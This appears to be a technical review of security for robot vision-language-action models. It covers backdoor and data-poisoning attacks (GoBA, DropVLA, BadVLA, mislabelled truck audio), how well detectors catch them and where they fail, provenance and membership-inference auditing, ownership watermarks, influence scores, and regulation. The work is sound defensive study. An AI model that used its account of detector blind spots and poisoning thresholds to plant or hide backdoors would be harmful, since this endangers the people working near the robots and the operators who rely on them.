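TrustVLA's strong results come from two attacks that aim only to make the robot fail. *TMT* tested TrustVLA and nine other detectors on two more attacks. GoBA sends the robot to a different goal when a particular box is in view. DropVLA, a later version of the TabVLA attack, opens the gripper. The detectors were trained on normal runs of three tasks and tested on the other seven tasks in the group.

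| Attack | TrustVLA: caught | TrustVLA: false alarms | TMT: caught | TMT: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 18.0% | 50.9% | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA | 0.4% | 0.4% | 73.6% | 0% |

TrustVLA caught only 18.6% of GoBA attacks even when it had normal runs from every task, so unfamiliar tasks don't explain the low detection rate. BadVLA may be easy to detect, because its trigger greatly changes the network's internal representation, whereas a robot redirected by GoBA reaches for and grasps objects much as it normally does.

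TMT's own detector has two parts. One checks whether the network's input representations look normal, and the other checks how they change between two neighbouring layers. Most detections on unfamiliar tasks come from the second part, but it selects which layers to compare only after the first part has caught an attack on a familiar task. The DropVLA result therefore depends on that earlier detection. The first part alone caught 15.2% of DropVLA runs on the unfamiliar tasks.

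With an 8.6% false-alarm rate, a robot that does 200 unfamiliar jobs a day would also stop needlessly about 17 times a day. In a smaller test on a real arm running π0.5, TMT caught every GoBA run on two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm. RND, an older and simpler method for detecting novelty, did the same, which suggests that the tasks were too easy to show which detector is better.

### Limits on force, speed and workspace

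A robot's controller can limit the damage from an attack without detecting it. Zhang and colleagues note that industrial arms enforce limits on joint position, speed, acceleration, torque and contact force. If a policy outputs a command outside those limits, the controller may reduce the movement, reject the command or stop the robot. The policy cannot learn to bypass these limits as long as separate, untampered software enforces them.

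A control barrier function is one way to enforce a boundary smoothly. If $d$ is the distance from the gripper to the edge of its permitted workspace, the filter requires

$$
\dot d \ge -\alpha d ,
$$

where $\dot d$ is the rate at which that distance changes and $\alpha$ is a constant. With $\alpha$ set to 2 per second, the gripper may approach the edge at 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres away, but at only 0.02 from 1 centimetre. When the policy asks for more, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted movement.

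Speed limits reduce harm in a collision because an arm moving at half the speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy. A workspace limit could also have prevented the arm from hitting a table, one of the unsafe actions in *When Attention Betrays*. Both limits work equally well against a backdoor, a shortcut or a programming error, so they are worth having even if a developer has no reason to suspect the data.

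They do nothing about wrong actions that are physically normal. Zhang and colleagues give two examples, inserting a battery the wrong way round and putting an object in the wrong container. A check on the task itself might catch these. PROTEA does this for written plans, but a VLA produces no plan to check. In the FANUC and xArm tests, the robot dropped a screw or a roll of solder wire by opening its gripper during a lift, and the controller has to allow the gripper to open.

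## Auditing where robot training data came from, 2025 to 2026

If a factory robot starts dropping screws, an auditor can try to find out whether a dataset has changed since it was recorded, who recorded it, whether the robot's policy was trained on it, and whether it caused the drops. Standard cryptography can determine whether a file has changed. Tracing a movement back to particular training episodes is much harder, and the methods for doing so are recent and require a lot of computation.

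### Has the data changed?

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one pixel of a video produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer who stores an episode's hash when the episode arrives can recompute it before training and detect any change made in between.

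A Merkle tree does this for a whole collection with a single number. Suppose a dataset has four episodes, $e_1$ to $e_4$. Writing $\Vert$ for joining two numbers end to end, the developer computes

$$
h_i = \mathrm{hash}(e_i), \qquad h_{12} = \mathrm{hash}(h_1 \Vert h_2), \qquad h_{34} = \mathrm{hash}(h_3 \Vert h_4), \qquad r = \mathrm{hash}(h_{12} \Vert h_{34}).
$$

The final value $r$ is the root. If somebody edits $e_3$, then $h_3$ changes, and so do $h_{34}$ and $r$. The tree also lets an auditor confirm that $e_3$ belongs to the dataset using only $e_3$, $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $r$. The auditor computes $h_3$ from $e_3$, works upwards and compares the result with $r$. For the 22,900 volunteer episodes behind SmolVLA, checking one episode would take 15 extra hashes, or 480 bytes.

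Legitimate processing also changes hashes. Shukor and colleagues rewrote instructions and renamed cameras before they trained SmolVLA, and even recompressing a video would change its hash. An auditor therefore needs a record of each processing step that includes the script and the hashes before and after it ran. Anyone can then rerun a script that renames cameras and confirm its output. A captioning model may write different captions on every run, so the developer would have to save the captions it produced.

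The stored hash also needs protection, because an intruder who can replace an episode may be able to replace the hash next to it.

### Who made it?

A digital signature links the root $r$ to whoever holds a particular private key. The contributor uses this key to sign $r$ and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. One signature covers every episode under the root, and an intruder who alters the files can't produce a valid new signature without the private key.

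Signatures would stop someone who breaks into a hosting platform and edits the files there, but not a dishonest contributor who signs a poisoned episode, because a valid signature proves only that the episode has not changed since signing. Bühler and Schutera could have signed their three "!Imperio" episodes, and every check would have passed. Somebody also has to confirm that each key belongs to a real person or laboratory, since one attacker can easily create many keys.

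Once somebody finds a poisoned episode, the developer can look up everything else signed with the same key. Keys are more reliable for this than DROID's contributor identifiers, which anyone with permission to edit the files could change. A robot controller that signed each episode during recording would leave less time for tampering, but the operator could still perform the wrong task on camera.

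A signature also contains no information about how the contributor recorded the data. Many datasets come with a datasheet for this purpose, a written account of who collected the data, why, and how it was processed. A good datasheet for robot data would give the camera positions, the operators' instructions and the control convention, including whether +1 means an open or a closed gripper. A datasheet's accuracy depends on the person who writes it.

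An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of all the datasets, models and software libraries that went into a product, with their suppliers, versions, licences and hashes. Two common formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. Both began as formats for ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets.

For the Lego policy, a full bill of materials would list the 320 local episodes, the SmolVLA checkpoint, the 481 community datasets used to train that checkpoint, and the vision-language model it was built on. If a researcher later found poison in one of the 481 datasets, the robot's owner could search the list for that dataset. This is the main practical benefit, and one reason government agencies now recommend keeping provenance records. But the list contains only what suppliers know and choose to declare. If the developer of the vision-language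 model has not published its web data, the list can identify the model only by name and version, not the data it was trained on.

Publishers can sign models as well as data. They hash each file of a checkpoint and sign the list of hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has released a specification and tools for this. A customer can then confirm that the downloaded weights are the ones the publisher released, which would reveal whether someone had replaced them on the hosting site. Signing wouldn't help against the attacker that Zhou and colleagues consider, because that attacker is the publisher and would sign the backdoored checkpoint.

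Signing a dataset and a checkpoint doesn't prove that the checkpoint was trained on that dataset. A supplier could sign and publish clean episodes, then sign a checkpoint trained on other data.

### Did this model train on it?

Auditors can use membership inference to estimate whether a policy was trained on a particular recorded episode. A policy usually predicts actions more accurately for moments it trained on than for new ones. An auditor can give the policy the image and instruction from a moment in the episode and compare its predicted action with the recorded one. A very small error is a sign that the episode was in the training data.

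Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned OpenVLA, π0-fast and π0.5 on half of the demonstrations in each of four groups of LIBERO tasks. They then tested how well membership inference could distinguish those demonstrations from the half they had held out.

Some tests used the probabilities the model assigns to possible actions, which an outsider often can't obtain. Others used only the action the model outputs. Peng and colleagues call this black-box access, but the auditor still has to feed recorded images into the model and can't just watch a robot at work. The table gives results, averaged over the four groups, for a test that compares the model's action with the recorded one at a single moment. The second column is the chance that the test rates a random training example as more like training data than a random outside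 example. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Correct ranking | Found with 5% false positives | With 1% | With 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 92% | 80% | 70% | 58% |
| π0-fast | 97% | 92% | 73% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 93% | 66% | 33% | 6% |

An auditor who can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 0.1% would find more than half of OpenVLA's training examples but very few of π0.5's, even though the models look about equally exposed in the ranking column. Access to probabilities greatly increased the share found for π0-fast, to 95% at the same false-positive rate.

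Averaging the error over a whole episode worked much better. It identified at least 96% of the training episodes for every model and task group, with no false positives. However, each of these tests used only 100 episodes from outside the training data, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Another test, which measured only how smoothly the model's actions followed one another, was nearly perfect on OpenVLA but barely better than guessing on π0.5.

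The models had many chances to memorise these episodes. OpenVLA trained for at least 25,000 steps, with 128 samples per step, on about 200 episodes, so it must have trained on each one dozens of times. Peng and colleagues did not test pretraining, because of the cost. A general checkpoint may have been trained on each episode only a few times, so the results don't show whether volunteers could detect their own uploads in such a checkpoint.

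A developer who wanted to hide what data it used could also interfere with the test. Randomly switching off parts of OpenVLA's network while it ran reduced correct ranking to 72%, and the robot still completed 67% of its tasks.

### When a match is evidence

A match can't prove that a company trained on an episode unless the auditor has a valid false-positive rate, meaning how often the test flags episodes the company never used. The rate is valid only if the comparison episodes resemble the suspect ones in everything except whether the model trained on them.

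*Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that two sets of images commonly used to evaluate such tests did not meet this condition. In one, the training images came from a collection gathered before 2014, and the outside images dated from after 2024. A small image classifier, trained on 300 of these images without access to the audited model, ranked 99% of pairs correctly, better than any of the actual membership tests. When Zhu and colleagues took the training and outside images from random splits of the same collection, no membership test ranked more than 60% of pairs correctly, and most were close to 50%.

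Robot data is especially likely to cause this mistake because images from different laboratories are easy to tell apart. If a laboratory compared its own published episodes with another laboratory's, the test might only detect differences in furniture. Peng and colleagues' results are more convincing because both halves of their comparison came from the same task groups. For one group, they also ran the test on OpenVLA before fine-tuning, and it ranked 50% of pairs correctly. After 1,000 training steps it ranked 80% correctly, so the training must have caused the difference. Zhu and colleagues likewise expect membership tests to be feasible after repeated fine-tuning on a small dataset.

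A laboratory that expects a dispute can prepare for one before publishing. It could record ten pairs of similar episodes, toss a coin for each pair, publish the episode that the coin selects and keep the other secret. If a company never trained on the published episodes, each has an even chance of looking more like training data than its secret twin. The chance that all ten do is

$$
\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1{,}024} .
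$$

This holds for any membership test, because the false-positive rate comes from the coin tosses. A positive result would show that the company used the dataset, but not which episodes it used.

Even a valid false-positive rate is easy to misread. Suppose a test detects 60% of the episodes that a model trained on and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and that the model trained on 1% of the candidates. The probability that it trained on a flagged episode is

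$$
\frac{0.60 \times 0.01}{0.60 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.0060}{0.0555} \approx 0.11 .
$$

Out of 10,000 candidates, the test would correctly flag 60 and wrongly flag 495. With the same detection rate but 0.1% false positives, the probability that a flag is correct would be about 86%. If the auditor already had good reason to suspect the company and put the probability at 50%, a match on the original test would raise it to 92%. How likely a match is to be correct therefore depends on both the false positive rate and the auditor's prior evidence.

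### Marks that identify a copied model

A company may also want to know whether someone has copied its finished model. Comparing behaviour is a poor test, since two good policies move a robot in much the same way. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' responses to a set of chosen inputs. On a scale where 1 means identical, an unrelated model scored 0.998 against the protected model, and a fine-tuned copy scored 0.999.

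GuardVLA plants a harmless backdoor as an ownership mark. The owner adds a faint pattern encoding a six-bit message to the training images but leaves the actions unchanged, so the model still learns its normal job. The owner also trains comparison models, one on unaltered images and one on images with other messages.

The owner then trains two replacement parts to distinguish the marked model from the comparison models. One replaces the layer that passes image features to the language model, and the other is a classifier that replaces the part that produces actions. To test a suspect model, the owner first checks that it still performs its tasks, then installs the two parts and reads the probability that the mark is present. Nothing triggers the mark in ordinary use, because it produces a response only when these parts are installed.

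Sun and colleagues ran the tests in simulation on OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and a smaller model, VLA-Adapter. Marked models scored between 99.7% and 100%, and unmarked ones at most 0.6%. Task success rose in some groups and fell by up to 2.8 percentage points in others. The mark remained after fine-tuning on a different group of tasks. It also remained when they compressed the weights to four bits or trained against the detector, although each reduced the robot's success rate from 96.8% to about 86%.

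The weak point is again the false-positive rate. In an earlier design with only the classifier, an official model without any mark scored 98% and would have been falsely accused. Adding the replacement layer cut that score to 0.01%. But the procedure sets its threshold using many scores from the same two comparison models, so it measures how much scores vary within those models and gives little information about how an unrelated third model would score. A court would probably want results for dozens of independently trained models.

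A match is evidence that one set of weights descends from another, but not evidence about the data. The mark would give the same result whether a thief fine-tuned the copy on poisoned or clean episodes. A new model that a rival trained on the owner's original recordings, without the pattern, would presumably not match. The accused company must also let the verifier install the replacement parts, and it may refuse.

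### Did it cause this behaviour?

A bad training episode doesn't always make a policy worse. The most direct way to measure an episode's effect is to delete it, retrain and test the robot again. For the 320 Lego episodes, that would mean training 320 extra policies and running each several times, so researchers estimate the effect instead.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, used influence functions, which estimate how a result would change if training gave slightly more weight to one example. Let $J$ be the average outcome of a run, counting a success as 1 and a failure as −1. Let $\ell(\xi)$ be the behaviour-cloning loss on demonstration $\xi$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. The influence of the demonstration is

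$$
\Psi(\xi) = -\,\nabla_\theta J^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\xi) .
$$

The negative gradient $-\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)$ is the direction in which extra weight on the demonstration would move the policy's parameters. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data limits that change. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ converts the resulting change in parameters into a change in success. A negative score means the demonstration is probably reducing the policy's success.

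$\nabla_\theta J$ is hard to calculate because it depends on friction, weight and everything else that happens when the robot moves. Agia and colleagues estimate it from real runs. They let the trained policy attempt the task, record whether each run succeeded, and calculate how much each demonstration encouraged the actions that the robot took. A demonstration's score rises if it encouraged the actions in successful runs and falls if it encouraged those in failed runs.

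Suppose the robot succeeds once and fails once. Demonstration A raised the log-probability of the robot's actions by 0.3 in the success and 0.1 in the failure, and demonstration B raised it by 0.1 and 0.5. Apart from a scaling factor, A scores $(0.3-0.1)/2 = 0.1$ and B scores $(0.1-0.5)/2 = -0.2$, so the developer would remove B first.

Two of the tests on a real Franka arm resemble the accidental data problems in earlier sections. In one, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding and the rest used lifting. The team then shifted the weight inside the bin, a change the camera could not detect, and sliding stopped working. The original policy always slid the bin, so it always failed. Policies trained on data chosen with CUPID succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

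In the other test, the robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out sideways or upwards depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement appeared more often with one background colour, so the policy learned to rely on the colour and succeeded in 44% of runs. CUPID gave low scores to the demonstrations that taught this shortcut, and removing them raised success to 84%. Each figure comes from 25 runs, but the difference is large. Methods that scored demonstrations by quality alone helped little on either task, because they favoured the more uniform movements, which were the wrong ones.

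Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, started from datamodels, which predict a policy's performance from the list of episodes it trained on. In the simplest version, the developer trains many policies on random subsets of the data, measures each one and fits a score $\tau_i$ to every episode so that

$$
\text{predicted performance on } D' = \sum_{i \in D'} \tau_i .
$$

If policies trained with a certain episode succeed 70% of the time and otherwise similar policies without it succeed 60% of the time, the episode's score is about 0.1. Training hundreds of VLAs this way would take too much compute, so for larger models Dass and colleagues calculate how the result of a single training run would change with small changes in each episode's weight. They also measure prediction error on a few held-out demonstrations of the target task instead of running robot trials. This substitute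 is risky because models with low prediction error have often driven badly, but in their comparison it reduced success only slightly.

DataMIL used scores to select useful training data from large collections. On 50 simulated tasks, where the pool mixed expert and poor demonstrations, policies trained on the selected tenth did 10% better than those trained with the best rival method. DataMIL also selected helpful episodes from Open X-Embodiment for a Tiago robot, a type that did not appear in the pool. The highest- and lowest-ranked episodes tended to look alike and often came from the same dataset, so a person reviewing the videos would have had trouble telling them apart.

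### Could these scores find poison?

The main experiments in both papers used unsuitable or badly performed data, with no planted poison. The results suggest that the scores could find poison that makes a robot worse at its ordinary work, since that is close to what the teams tested.

Poisoned episodes that plant a backdoor hardly affect a run without the trigger. Influence scores based on clean runs would therefore be close to zero for these episodes, even if the backdoor worked perfectly. An attacker could also attach the trigger to good demonstrations, as in the driving attack that falsified no actions. The poisoned episodes might then get high scores, and a developer who kept only the highest-scoring tenth of the data would keep them.

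Poisoned demonstrations should be easier to find after an accident. If the owner has recordings of runs in which the trigger was present, the same calculation can rank the demonstrations by how much they encouraged the robot's actions in those runs. The poisoned ones should rank near the top, because no others connect the trigger with those actions. The recycling bin test is encouraging, since CUPID worked even though every run had failed.

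Influence scores may miss poisoned episodes that teach the same thing, because removing any one of them may change very little. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their scores ignore such interactions. Once a policy fits an episode almost perfectly, the gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)$ is close to zero, which can hide the episode's influence. The auditor also needs the training data, but a company that downloads a checkpoint usually has only the weights. Scoring a full dataset with CUPID takes about as much computing as training the policy, and DataMIL takes several times as much. A laboratory could test whether these methods find poisoned data by adding three "!Imperio" episodes to 320 clean ones, recording some triggered failures and checking where the three rank.

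### Proofs of training

Influence scores and membership tests work backwards from a finished model. A developer could instead produce evidence during training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for language models. The developer commits to a dataset by publishing its Merkle root, fine-tunes a public model and generates a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a calculation without seeing its private inputs. The proof covers the starting weights, the choice of examples and every update. It can also enforce a limit on how much of the training comes from one source.

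For a robot, such a proof would link the signed dataset to the signed checkpoint. A customer who pays someone else to train a policy could rule out secret extra episodes and an altered loss like the one in *BadVLA*, because the proof would be valid only for the declared data and procedure. Poison in the declared dataset or a backdoor in the starting checkpoint would remain, and the proof would still be valid.

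Akgül and colleagues report that anyone can check the final proof, a file of 4 to 6 megabytes, in less than 0.2 seconds. Producing it takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step. At that rate, proving the 25,000 steps that Peng and colleagues used for OpenVLA would take 4.9 to 9 days if done one step at a time, compared with about 17 hours for the training itself. Proving could take much longer for a VLA, because each of those steps involved 128 camera images. The system also handles only fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights, so it couldn't cover the pretraining of a general model. It uses rounded arithmetic that made the language models slightly worse at predicting text, and the effect on a robot that has to insert a peg is unknown.

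Instead of repeating the whole training run, an auditor could spot-check it. The developer would save the weights at 100 points during training, and the auditor would rerun ten of the stretches between them, chosen at random. This would take a tenth of the original computing, or less than two hours for OpenVLA. Results on graphics processors can vary slightly between runs, so the auditor would have to accept small differences. If the developer cheated in 20 of the 100 stretches, the auditor would have about a 90% chance of catching it, but only a 10% chance if the developer cheated in one. How well spot checks work therefore depends on how many dishonest steps it takes to plant a backdoor that lasts until the end of training.

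## Data security for robots and AI in critical infrastructure, 2025 to 2026

Companies that run power grids, waterworks and roads often buy their AI systems and may be unable to audit them, because most of the methods in the previous section need the training data or close access to the model. The harm a poisoned model could do there depends largely on whether it monitors the equipment or controls it.

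### Watching equipment and controlling it

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The document sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery. The last column below is an inference from those uses.

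| Where in the plant | Uses of AI | What a wrong output could do |
|---|---|---|
| Local controllers | Spotting anomalies, balancing loads, keeping a process in a safe state | Change the process before anyone notices |
| Control systems for one process | Warning operators of early signs of a fault | Hide a fault or raise a false alarm |
| Systems for the whole site | Predicting maintenance, advising operators | Delay a repair or cause an unnecessary one |
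| Business networks | Improving workflows, analysing exported plant data | Mislead planners or security staff |

The list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show how common each is. Most of the uses are monitoring or advice, and only the one in the first row directly affects the process. The agencies urge caution with AI that influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

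None of these examples is a robot, but energy and water companies do use drones, pipe crawlers and four-legged robots, mostly to photograph equipment, read gauges and look for leaks. These inspection robots monitor the plant but control only their own movement, whereas a robot that turned valves or threw switches would control the plant directly. When a vendor calls an inspection robot "AI-powered", the term could refer to the software that reads the gauges, the policy that moves the legs, or both. Poisoning the gauge reader could hide a fault, and poisoning the walking policy could send the robot into a person or a live conductor. The VLA experiments in earlier sections took place in laboratories and simulators, so they are not evidence that any utility uses such policies for this work.

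### How site recordings come back as an update

Suppose a power company buys a four-legged robot that walks through a substation every night and photographs its gauges. The robot stores the images along with its position and joint readings, and the company sends all of this to the vendor. The vendor, or a labelling firm it hires, marks where each needle points and whether anything looks damaged. The vendor combines these images with those from other customers, trains a new model on them, tests it and sends it to every customer as an update.

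The power company can no longer track its data after the first transfer. CISA and its partners advise operators to find out where a vendor stores such data and who can change it, especially if the vendor works remotely or in another country. They also recommend a contract that states whether the vendor may train on the data. Refusing permission would keep details of the substation out of a model that other customers use. But the model would then learn nothing from this substation's gauges and lighting, so a shortcut it had learned elsewhere would be more likely to fail there.

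The agencies prefer systems that push data out of the plant, so that nobody outside needs a permanent connection into it. This protects the control network from intruders, but model updates still have to come in, and they can bring in a poisoned model. The agencies also recommend testing AI systems on separate equipment before using them in production. That would catch a model that reads gauges badly, but probably not one with a backdoor.

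Pooling also exposes each customer to poisoned data from the others. If 40 customers each send 2,000 substation images a month and an attacker at one of them alters 200, the altered images make up 10% of that customer's data but only 0.25% of the 80,000 in the pool. Pooling protects the other 39 customers fairly well if the effect depends on the share of poisoned images. But if it depends mainly on their number, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, all 40 could receive a backdoored update.

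### A traffic classifier that stopped recognising trucks

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, measured how poisoned labels can affect an infrastructure model outside robotics. The model identifies vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. A traffic authority could use such a classifier to measure congestion or detect heavy vehicles where they are banned. The recordings cover six classes, but 84.4% are cars and 2.7% are trucks.

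Dahme assumed an attacker who could edit the label files, such as someone at a labelling firm. The attacker left the audio unchanged and changed 48 truck labels to "car", about 0.5% of the dataset. Over three training runs, a small neural network trained on the altered data classified an average of 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack.

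Overall accuracy hides this failure because it weights each class by how common it is. If class $c$ makes up a share $\beta_c$ of the test recordings and the model gets a fraction $a_c$ of them right, then

$$
\text{accuracy} = \sum_c \beta_c\, a_c .
$$

If the model recognised every truck before the attack and 4.3% of them afterwards, accuracy would fall by $0.027 \times 0.957$, or about 2.6 percentage points. Even if it missed every truck, accuracy would fall by only 2.7 points. A developer might mistake a drop that small for ordinary variation between training runs. A model that called every vehicle a car would score 84.4%, only 3.2 points below the real one, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model recognises any of the rarer vehicles.

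The same problem would affect the inspection robot. If three images in every thousand show a leak, a model that never reports one is 99.7% accurate. The faults an operator most needs to find are usually rare, so missing them barely lowers accuracy.

Scoring each class separately would have exposed the attack on trucks immediately, unless the attacker had also changed the test labels. Dahme also tested a version that added a small visual patch to the poisoned recordings' spectrograms, the images of sound that the network takes as input. The patch was meant as a trigger, but the wrong labels were enough by themselves, and the network misclassified 94.87% of trucks with or without the patch.

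The 0.5% figure understates the attack, because the training set had only about 182 trucks and the attacker mislabelled roughly 26% of them. Most of the trucks, about 134, were still labelled correctly, so I would expect a well-trained network to answer "truck". The results are also hard to reconcile. Accuracy should have fallen by about 2.6 points but did not fall at all. That would make sense if the unpoisoned network had already missed most trucks, but Dahme reports that it mistook almost none of them for cars. In another test, Dahme reports changing 192 truck labels, more than the training set contained. The experiment should be repeated, since it used one small model and comes from a single-author preprint. Whatever a repeat finds, mislabelling a small share of a dataset can still corrupt a large share of a rare class.

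### What the security agencies recommend

The US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide is for organisations that use AI, including infrastructure operators, and covers three risks: the data supply chain, deliberately poisoned data and data drift.

Third-party data poses a supply-chain risk because it may already be bad when it arrives, or someone may change it later. For example, some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. An attacker can buy those domains and replace the images. According to the agencies, buying enough of them to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. A developer can detect the swap if whoever compiled the list also published a hash of each image.

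The second attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages at known times. An attacker can edit pages just before Wikipedia makes a copy, leaving editors no time to undo the changes. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Hashes don't prevent this attack because the published copy contains the false text from the start. Both attacks matter for robots because VLAs build on models trained on web images and text.

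The agencies ask operators to protect the data they hold by checking hashes, restricting access, encrypting files and keeping a record that nobody can rewrite, in which each change is signed by the person who made it. If the record fails its check before a training run, the developer should stop and investigate. New data and user feedback, which for a fleet of robots would include the operators' success marks, need the same protection as the original training data.

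The agencies recommend countering poisoned data by looking for anomalies, filtering the dataset before every training run and combining several models' outputs by vote. They also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it, though they limit this advice to cases with few poisoned examples. Later results from Souly and colleagues cast doubt on this advice, because extra clean text did little to weaken the backdoor.

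Drift occurs when the data a model receives gradually stops resembling its training data, for example because a plant installs new gauges or a sensor starts reporting in different units. The agencies ask operators to monitor inputs and outputs and retrain the model when necessary. They say slow changes in performance usually indicate drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to indicate an attack. I would not rely on this distinction to find a backdoor, which may have no effect for months. A sudden fall in accuracy can also have an innocent cause, such as a change of units.

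The December principles focus on how operators use AI systems. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep a person involved in important decisions, define the limits of safe behaviour and keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control. They want vendors to disclose where AI is embedded in a product and to notify customers who might receive unsafe advice from the AI. They also want operators to be able to switch AI features off.

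The distinction between a malicious contributor and later tampering cuts across both guides. The assessments below are inferences from how each measure works:

| Recommendation | Against a malicious contributor | Against later tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | No, but a signature helps trace the source | Yes |
| Permanent record of changes | Only for tracing the source | Yes |
| Access limits and encryption | No, if the contributor has permission to add data | Partly |
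| Checks before accepting data | Partly | No |
| Anomaly checks before each training run | Partly | Partly |
| Several models that vote | Yes, if the poison affects only a few | Yes, under the same condition |
| Supplier's certificate | Weak, since it covers only known problems | Weak |
| Human approval, safe limits, manual fallback | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |

Human approval works only if the person can independently check the AI's answer. An operator who sees only the label "car" on a screen has no reason to object. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors or what they can see and hear themselves. A scale in the road could reveal trucks mislabelled as cars, and a pressure sensor could show that a robot has misread a gauge. These checks work whether the error comes from poisoned data, drift or a dirty camera lens.

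Operators may ignore all of this advice. The December document states that any action under it is voluntary.

### What European law requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 10 requires them to manage their training data properly, including its collection, origin, labelling and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires the systems to resist attack, including, where appropriate, through measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data or pretrained components. It could therefore cover a backdoored checkpoint as well as poisoned training episodes.

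These duties apply to AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under a change made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a safety component is one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. According to the accompanying recital, purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance do not count as safety functions.

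A robot that reads gauges to help plan maintenance would therefore probably not be high-risk, while one that warns workers of gas leaks probably would. A truck classifier that collects congestion statistics would probably fall outside the definition, but one that keeps heavy vehicles off a weak bridge might fall within it. The provider decides what a system is for, so it has some influence over whether the data rules apply. The Commission's guidance on these borderline cases was still a draft in July 2026, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

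The 2026 amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. For critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Robots may also come under machinery law and cybersecurity law:

| What the rules cover | Law | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in critical infrastructure | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
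| AI in certain other regulated products | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, including most industrial robots | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with added AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Most products that connect to a network or another device | Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |

The amendment removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect the duties on data and resistance to attack. Eurogip, a French occupational-safety body, expects in its analysis *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Before the new requirements apply, the Machinery Regulation will already oblige manufacturers to protect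 safety-critical software and data against corruption. That obligation covers later tampering more clearly than it covers a poisoned dataset that the manufacturer accepted in good faith.

As worded, the exemption for machinery applies only to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, not to those that are high-risk because of their role in infrastructure. A leak-detecting robot in a gas network might therefore have to satisfy both laws.

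The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to design connected products securely, list their software components, fix vulnerabilities and report any that attackers are actively exploiting. A backdoor in a robot's weights could plausibly count as a vulnerability under the Act, but unlike the AI Act, it has no detailed rules on training data. The law firm Freshfields reports that a separate package of changes to EU data and cybersecurity law was still under negotiation in mid-2026, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

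Older systems may escape the AI Act's duties for longer. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Neither this provision nor its explanatory recital mentions retraining. A vendor could argue that a monthly update trained on new site data leaves the design unchanged, even though poisoned data would enter through such updates. A regulator might disagree, and the answer will matter a great deal for robots that learn from their own use.

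### How much operators can see

An operator can apply this advice only if it knows which models it uses and where their data came from. *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, a March 2026 white paper from the innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), reports that 78% of workshop participants described their organisation's view of its AI supply chain as limited or partial. It also reports that 28% had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

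These percentages correspond to 14 and 5 of the 18 people surveyed, who came from 13 organisations. With so few answers, the true share with a limited view could be anywhere from about half to more than nine tenths, even if the participants were typical. They may not have been, since people who attend a workshop on supply-chain security probably think about the subject more than most. The sectors named include transport and logistics but not energy or water.

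The white paper's explanations are more useful than its percentages. When an organisation outsources data collection and labelling, it may not know who did the work, and errors become hard to trace once a model has learned from them. A company that uses a pretrained model inherits behaviour learned from data the company has never examined. Small devices in the field may also lack security updates or monitoring. The inspection robot could have all of these problems.

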